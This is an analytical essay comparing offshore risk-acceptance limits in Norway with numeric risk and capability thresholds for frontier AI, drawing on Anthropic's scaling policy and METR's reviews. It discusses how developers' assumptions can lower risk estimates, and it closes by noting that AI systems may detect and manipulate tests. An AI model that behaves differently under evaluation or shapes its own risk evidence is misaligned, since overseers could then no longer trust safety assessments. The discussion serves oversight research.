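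He also suggests that the regulator could tie the limits to accident statistics. This would be difficult with deaths alone. Production installations had two fatal accidents in the twenty years to 2020. At that rate, a five-year period has a 61% chance of containing none, and a limit equal to the recent death rate would then be zero, which no platform could meet. The regulator would need to use near misses or predictions that include major accidents, and predictions would again depend on assumptions that analysts can adjust.

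A stricter limit would increase the incentive to adjust risk analyses. Vinnem's proposal gives the regulator control of the limit but not the calculation. The expert group's earlier suggestion of approving risk analyses addresses this more directly, and could be adopted with or without a stricter limit.

His advice was more modest than his ranking. He urged the regulator to wait for studies due in 2022, avoid major changes before 2030 and test small adjustments first. He meant his second choice, in which inspectors would press companies to tighten their limits under the existing rules. He thought the regulator could introduce this within months.

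### Why Aven and colleagues gave no ranking

Aven and colleagues rated the options on more than a dozen qualities, including continuous improvement, flexibility, transparency, clear responsibility and the demands on the regulator's staff. They agreed on each rating in internal meetings, using a five-step scale from "great advantage" to "great disadvantage". They did not add up the ratings, because deciding how much each quality matters is a value judgement.

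An example with invented scores shows how that judgement can change which option ranks higher. Suppose that dropping the requirement scores 5 for flexibility and 2 for transparency, while stricter requirements score 2 and 4. With equal weights, dropping the requirement has the higher average, 3.5 to 3. If transparency counts twice as much as flexibility, stricter requirements have the higher average, 3.3 to 3.

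The critics of numeric limits largely agree with Vinnem on transparency. Aven and colleagues write that criteria help companies make transparent and consistent decisions, and that the basis for a decision is harder to understand without them. They add that a system is easier to exploit the more it relies on trust, and that criteria can serve as a control. But they did not include resistance to manipulation among the qualities they rated. Doing so would have required them to judge whether a fixed number does more to prevent manipulation or to encourage it.

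They come closest to this question when they discuss stricter limits, which they fear could lead to a "game" about numbers instead of real improvements. This is plausible, since a stricter limit on fatal accident rates would be worth getting around, but they describe it as a danger, not something they had observed. They also suspect that strict limits might raise the standard of the worst platforms while holding back the best, because money would go towards whatever the limits cover.

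Their scoring puts the middle option at a disadvantage. They usually rated it between dropping the requirement and keeping the present system. If every rating were exactly halfway, its total would also be halfway, and it could never come first, whatever the weights. But a mixed system can have more of the advantages than an average suggests. Norway could keep the one-in-10,000 limit, which affects designs, and drop the requirement for company limits on fatal accident rates, which rarely do. Ordinary platforms would lose little protection. For unattended ones, as Vinnem points out, the regulator would have to settle how the remaining limit applies during visits.

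The team acknowledges that other people might have given different ratings. It says it would have rated stricter limits higher if it had assumed that an objective risk exists and that analysts can estimate it precisely. Few of the analysts in the British and Norwegian cases would have made that assumption. But the Dutch system shows that a limit can be useful without a perfectly objective risk. Different people do need to carry out the calculation in much the same way, and the regulator can do a good deal to make that happen.

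Both sides expect companies to like abolition best. Vinnem thinks it would give them even more flexibility than they have now, and Aven and colleagues say it would leave them most free to design their own risk management. We cannot tell from this preference whether companies would use the freedom to improve their analyses or to build cheaper platforms.

### What Norway has kept

Aven and colleagues found that no option clearly stood out. They noted that this could be a reason to continue as before, since changing the regulations takes time and carries its own risks.

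Norway's one-in-10,000 limit for main safety functions, the limit that matters most in design, was still in the regulations after Havtil's amendments of December 2025. This does not necessarily mean that the regulator has accepted Vinnem's arguments, because the limit stays in force by default and replacing it would take years.

Practice can change faster than regulations. In 2023, Aven and colleagues expected a new edition of NORSOK Z-013, the industry's standard for risk analysis, to appear in 2024 and to follow RISP in using specific criteria for specific situations. These could include the one-in-10,000 limit, a comparison with the industry's current level of safety, or both. Where a company relies on the comparison, an inspector will have to examine who chose the older platforms used in it and how closely the new platform resembles them.

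## Numeric risk thresholds for advanced AI

Most companies that develop advanced AI do not use a numeric limit on risk to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. They describe abilities that would call for stronger protection, such as significant help with making a biological weapon, and then argue that their protection is good enough. This resembles what some Norwegian critics wanted in place of fixed limits. The proposal in AI is to add numeric limits.

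### Thresholds for risk and for capability

An AI risk threshold is a stated probability and severity of harm above which a company should not develop or release a system, such as a 1 in 100 chance per year that people use the model to kill more than 1,000 others. A capability threshold is a stated ability of the system, such as guiding a science graduate through producing a known chemical weapon. Testers can determine, at least roughly, whether a model has that ability, but they cannot find the probability of a disaster by testing the model alone, because it also depends on how many people want to cause one and what obstacles they face.

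Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, drew on other industries to ask how AI companies could use risk thresholds. Companies that had already set thresholds had defined them by capability. Koessler and colleagues considered risk thresholds more principled, since they refer directly to the harm, but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommended that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, use this to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. They thought regulators should ultimately set the acceptable level of risk.

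This approach still requires an uncertain estimate of how much risk a given capability brings. But the company can make that estimate before it has a finished model waiting for release, when it does not yet know which answer would be convenient.

The European Union has made this timing part of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose drafting Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led, commits signatories to specifying "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and using them to decide whether to proceed with a model. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, each company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. But it must define measurable tiers based on capabilities in advance, so that it cannot loosen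 its tolerance just before a release.

The rule makes it harder to move the limit at the last minute, but a company could comply by setting a weak limit early. Norwegian operators also set their fatal accident rate limits well in advance, at about ten times the actual rate.

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has one of the more detailed company frameworks. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, AI systems that might sabotage important work, and automated research. For known weapons, the threshold is a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use them. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such a model make a strong argument that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, but it gives no figure for "significantly".

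Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a threshold has been crossed, and concedes that parties may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. Its earlier policy set specific testing requirements, such as spending 1% of computing power on drawing out a model's abilities and keeping a sixfold buffer before a threshold. In October 2024 the company replaced these with general requirements because it had found that specific methods could become outdated.

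### A constructed estimate

Suppose a regulator sets a threshold of 0.01 a year for the added risk that people use a new model to cause mass harm with a biological weapon. All the figures below are invented.

| Factor | Value | Where evidence might come from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful attempts a year | 50 | Plots that the police uncovered and attacks that became public |
| Share of attempts that use the model | 0.1 | Accounts that the company flags as suspicious |
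| Added chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.02 | Trials with harmless substitute tasks, and expert opinion |
| Chance that a success causes mass harm | 0.2 | A small number of past attacks |

The added risk is

50 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.02 a year,

or one additional disaster every 50 years. The model exceeds the threshold by a factor of two. Halving any one factor brings the result exactly to the threshold, and halving any two gives 0.005, which is a comfortable pass. An analyst could get there by assuming 25 attempts instead of 50 and an added chance of success of 0.01 instead of 0.02.

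The arithmetic works the same way as for an offshore refuge, but the evidence is much weaker. With pooled leak records covering a thousand platform-years, analysts can usually distinguish 0.10 leaks a year from 0.08. Nobody has comparable records of attempts to make biological weapons, because people keep such attempts secret. Analysts would also have to agree on what counts as an attempt. If they include everyone who asks a chatbot for instructions and soon gives up, the number of attempts rises and the chance that each one succeeds falls.

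The added chance of success is the factor best suited to an experiment, in which one group works with the model and another without it. But if 5% succeeded without the model and 7% with it, a company would need about 2,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. It also could not let participants make a real weapon, so it would have to judge how well success at a harmless substitute predicts success at the real task.

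Waiting to see whether such a disaster happens would hardly help either. Ten years without one are likely whether the true risk is 0.02 a year (an 82% chance) or 0.005 (95%), and the company will have replaced the model long before then.

Suppose each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and a reasonable range for the result is from one-ninth of the estimate to nine times the estimate, or about 0.002 to 0.18 a year. Honest analysts could therefore put the same model far below the threshold or far above it.

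The estimate is still somewhat useful to outsiders, who can substitute their own figures, as they could with an ignition probability. If they assume 100 attempts a year, for example, the risk doubles to 0.04.

### Choices that the developer controls

A developer can lower its risk estimate without falsifying a test result. For example, it decides how much effort to spend on drawing out the model's abilities, which researchers call elicitation. Suppose a model solves a dangerous task on 20% of tries. If the tries are independent, ten tries have an 89% chance of producing at least one solution. A company that reports only the single-try figure has measured it correctly, but an attacker who can recognise a good answer will keep asking. Anthropic's 2024 revision called for elicitation that matches the efforts expected of potential adversaries. This is the right standard, but the company still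 has to estimate how persistent those adversaries would be.

The added chance of success also depends on the baseline. Suppose an attempt succeeds 3% of the time without AI, 4.5% with rival models already available, and 5% with the new model. Compared with no AI, the new model adds 2 percentage points and the risk is 0.02 a year. Compared with the rival models, it adds half a point and the risk is 0.005. Either baseline is reasonable. But if four companies in turn release models that each add half a point to what was available before, all four pass at 0.005, even though together they have added 0.02.

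Anthropic calls the comparison with other companies' models a marginal risk analysis. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other models. If a marginal analysis plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the chief executive, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must all approve the risk report. This makes it harder to change the baseline quietly, but it does not prevent the sequence of small increases.

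Where experiments are lacking, the company has to choose experts and decide how to combine their answers. Suppose ten experts estimate the added chance of success at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 1, 1, 1.7, 2, 3 and 9 percentage points. The average is 2 points, which gives a risk of 0.02 a year, while the median of 1 point gives 0.01. The difference comes mostly from the expert who answered 9, who may be the least careful of the ten or the only one who has worked on such weapons.

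A survey can also have more ordinary flaws. Anthropic concluded in its February 2026 risk report that the risk from automated research was very low, and supported this with a survey about how people used its model. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, question framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative, which favoured its conclusion but could easily have been a mistake. METR found the evidence in the report inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

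Credit for safeguards can change the estimate more than any of these choices. Suppose that a filter stops the model from helping with 90% of harmful attempts. The risk falls from 0.02 to 0.002 a year. If half of the attackers find a route on which the filter does not run, it is

0.02 × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) = 0.011 a year,

and the model exceeds the threshold again, even though the filter works as well as before wherever it runs.

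Anthropic has disclosed a gap of this kind. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. An analyst who assumed that the filters ran on every chat during those eleven months would have been wrong, and tests of how well the filters recognise dangerous requests would not have revealed the error. The gap does not show that any contractor got dangerous help, and contractors are not a random sample of users.

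### Anthropic's threshold for the pace of research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research does contain a number. The company worries that AI systems could speed up the development of better AI systems so much that all the other dangers arrive very quickly. Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company also crosses it through "dramatic acceleration", which requires that

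- the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help
- automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling
- a continuation of the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The doubling is in the pace of progress, not the probability of harm, so this is a numeric threshold for capability rather than risk. A company could cross it while the risk of a catastrophe stayed low, or have a dangerous model without crossing it.

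Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms together have the effect of a ninefold increase in scale in one year. At double the rate, the increase would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling the pace is a stricter test than doubling researchers' productivity, because an experiment that takes half as long to write may still have to wait for a computer.

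The result also depends on which past period the company uses for comparison. Suppose a company's models would be expected to gain 10 points a year on some index without help from AI, gained 12 a year in their fastest sustained period, and now gain 21. The current pace is 2.1 times the expected rate but only 1.75 times the fastest past rate, so the company has not crossed the threshold. If someone decides that AI was already helping significantly during the fastest period, that period no longer counts. If the next fastest pace was 10 points a year, the company has then crossed the threshold with the same models.

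Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July. In the July version, it clarified that it would not cross the threshold if progress was steady or slowing overall, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. It argued that the trend might then continue instead of accelerating, whereas the threshold was meant to capture the start of rapid self-improvement. It admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

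The revision took effect on 8 July, a week before the reference date of Anthropic's next risk report, and settled an open question in the way that made the threshold harder to cross. An engineer who redefined the loss of an escape route a week before an offshore analysis was due would be expected to explain the change. Anthropic did publish its reasons with the revision, and they make sense for a threshold about acceleration. The date alone does not show that the company wanted to avoid crossing the threshold.

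### The August report and METR's objection

Anthropic published the risk report on 14 August 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the published text described the speed-up from AI as significant but below a factor of two. In the private version, the company was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that an overall speed-up of more than two seemed plausible.

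METR read the private version and used the company's own figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

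The company's central estimate of acceleration, 1.97, was below the threshold of two, just as a refuge impairment frequency of 0.985 in 1,000 is below a limit of one in 1,000. Its public statement was therefore true of that estimate, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company felt. Readers of the public version could reasonably have thought the estimate was well below the threshold.

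That is an understatement, but it is far from proof that anyone manipulated the analysis. The private report contained both the figures and the doubts, and Anthropic gave it to the evaluator that found the discrepancy. Anthropic also believed that its estimate was probably too high, which is another reason to write "less than two". Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July. Establishing manipulation would require earlier drafts, to see whether the company had written "roughly two" and then changed it because of the threshold.

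The measurements are also too imprecise to separate 1.97 from 2. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main analysis of a combined benchmark index gave 1.9. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. An analyst who wanted a result above or below 2 could find a defensible method that produced it.

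### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Readers cannot settle the matter themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, since competitors would want to know how a company doubled its pace. But the redactions also make readers rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, according to Brinsa.

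The evaluator kept control of its methods and conclusions and could disclose that redactions had affected them. Shortly before, it had worked under tighter terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covered another part of the August report, used only Anthropic's internal version, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during the publication process. But a right of veto can make reviewers more careful about what they write even if the company never uses it.

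Reviewing a cooperative company is also a weak test of the review process. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's earlier argument that risk was low, using drafts the company had shared. The reviewers acknowledged that their practices at the time would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. Offshore inspectors, by contrast, have legal powers to demand documents.

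Anthropic has disclosed a good deal of embarrassing information, including the gap in its filters. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi credited the company with revealing much that it did not have to, assuming it had not silently left out the worst. That assumption is reasonable for a company with a record of candour, but a fixed threshold was supposed to reduce the need for such trust.

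### Crossing the threshold on expected progress

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during the same weeks, so it had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compared successive versions of the filing. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 2 November, it added that this had already happened and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had determined that it met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models.

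A day earlier, the company had said in a safety document for its Claude Mythos 5.2 model that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the public assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, which was a firmer conclusion than the company had drawn from its private data. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the redacted evidence.

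Allowing expected progress to count makes sense for safety, because benchmark results measure how well past research worked, and a company that waits for them may act after the acceleration has begun. An offshore operator likewise strengthens a wall before an explosion happens. But a forecast is even harder to check than a benchmark. Zinner points out that the filing does not specify the future models, how much acceleration the company expects from them or when it expects it. The company's forecasts were also among the material that METR could not pass on.

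A company could use that freedom to put off crossing a threshold by forecasting slower progress. Anthropic did the opposite, declaring a threshold crossed that it did not think its current models had met. Critics who expect companies to manipulate their forecasts would not have expected this. Its motives may have been mixed, since a company that sells shares can face legal trouble if it fails to disclose a known risk, and some investors may welcome news that AI is speeding up its research.

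Failing a refuge criterion could halt an oil company's work, but crossing the threshold does not automatically halt Anthropic's. The company promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the threshold, it will wait until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. Whatever its competitors do, it plans ambitious security research, extensive logging of its AI development and systematic tests of how its models behave. When a risk report covers a model past the threshold and the public version omits important information, Anthropic must also obtain an external review, in which the reviewer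 sees nearly everything. A company that values secrecy, or expects to have to delay a model, would have some reason to stay below the threshold, but a weaker one than if crossing it always halted a release.

### How far the offshore comparison goes

AI developers write their own risk analyses, as oil companies do, and often set the risk limit too. Norwegian oil operators can set their own limits only for risk to people. At Anthropic, staff draft the risk report, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether it is adequate. The same two people propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. Anthropic thinks third parties that oversee all the relevant developers would probably be the best judges of the developers' safety arguments.

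A regulator could borrow part of the Dutch solution, in which the government prescribes the method. In the constructed estimate, the number of attempts and the chance that a success causes mass harm do not depend much on which developer's model the attacker uses. A government with access to secret intelligence could fix both figures for every developer. Each developer would then supply only its model's share of attempts and how much the model raises the chance of success. It could still reduce the result from 0.02 to 0.005 by halving both figures, but reviewers would have half as many assumptions to examine.

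Advanced AI differs in that it lacks comparable accident records. Dutch officials have old data on steam vessels and can argue about whether they apply to gas tanks. For AI, prescribing the number of attempts that analysts should assume would make their estimates consistent without making them accurate, and the government could not count on experience to correct the number.

AI systems also change much faster than offshore platforms. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the length of task a model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work, doubles about every 3.6 months on their largely software tasks. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so at that rate the length would grow by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2 between reports. An estimate of the added chance of success could be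 out of date before an outside reviewer finished reviewing it, whereas an offshore analysis can stay useful for years if nobody modifies the platform.

Unlike a wall on a platform, an AI system could also behave differently when it is being tested. Anthropic warns that AI systems may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests, and may eventually do much of the research behind their own risk assessments. Reviewers would then have to ask whether the model, as well as the company, had influenced the evidence.
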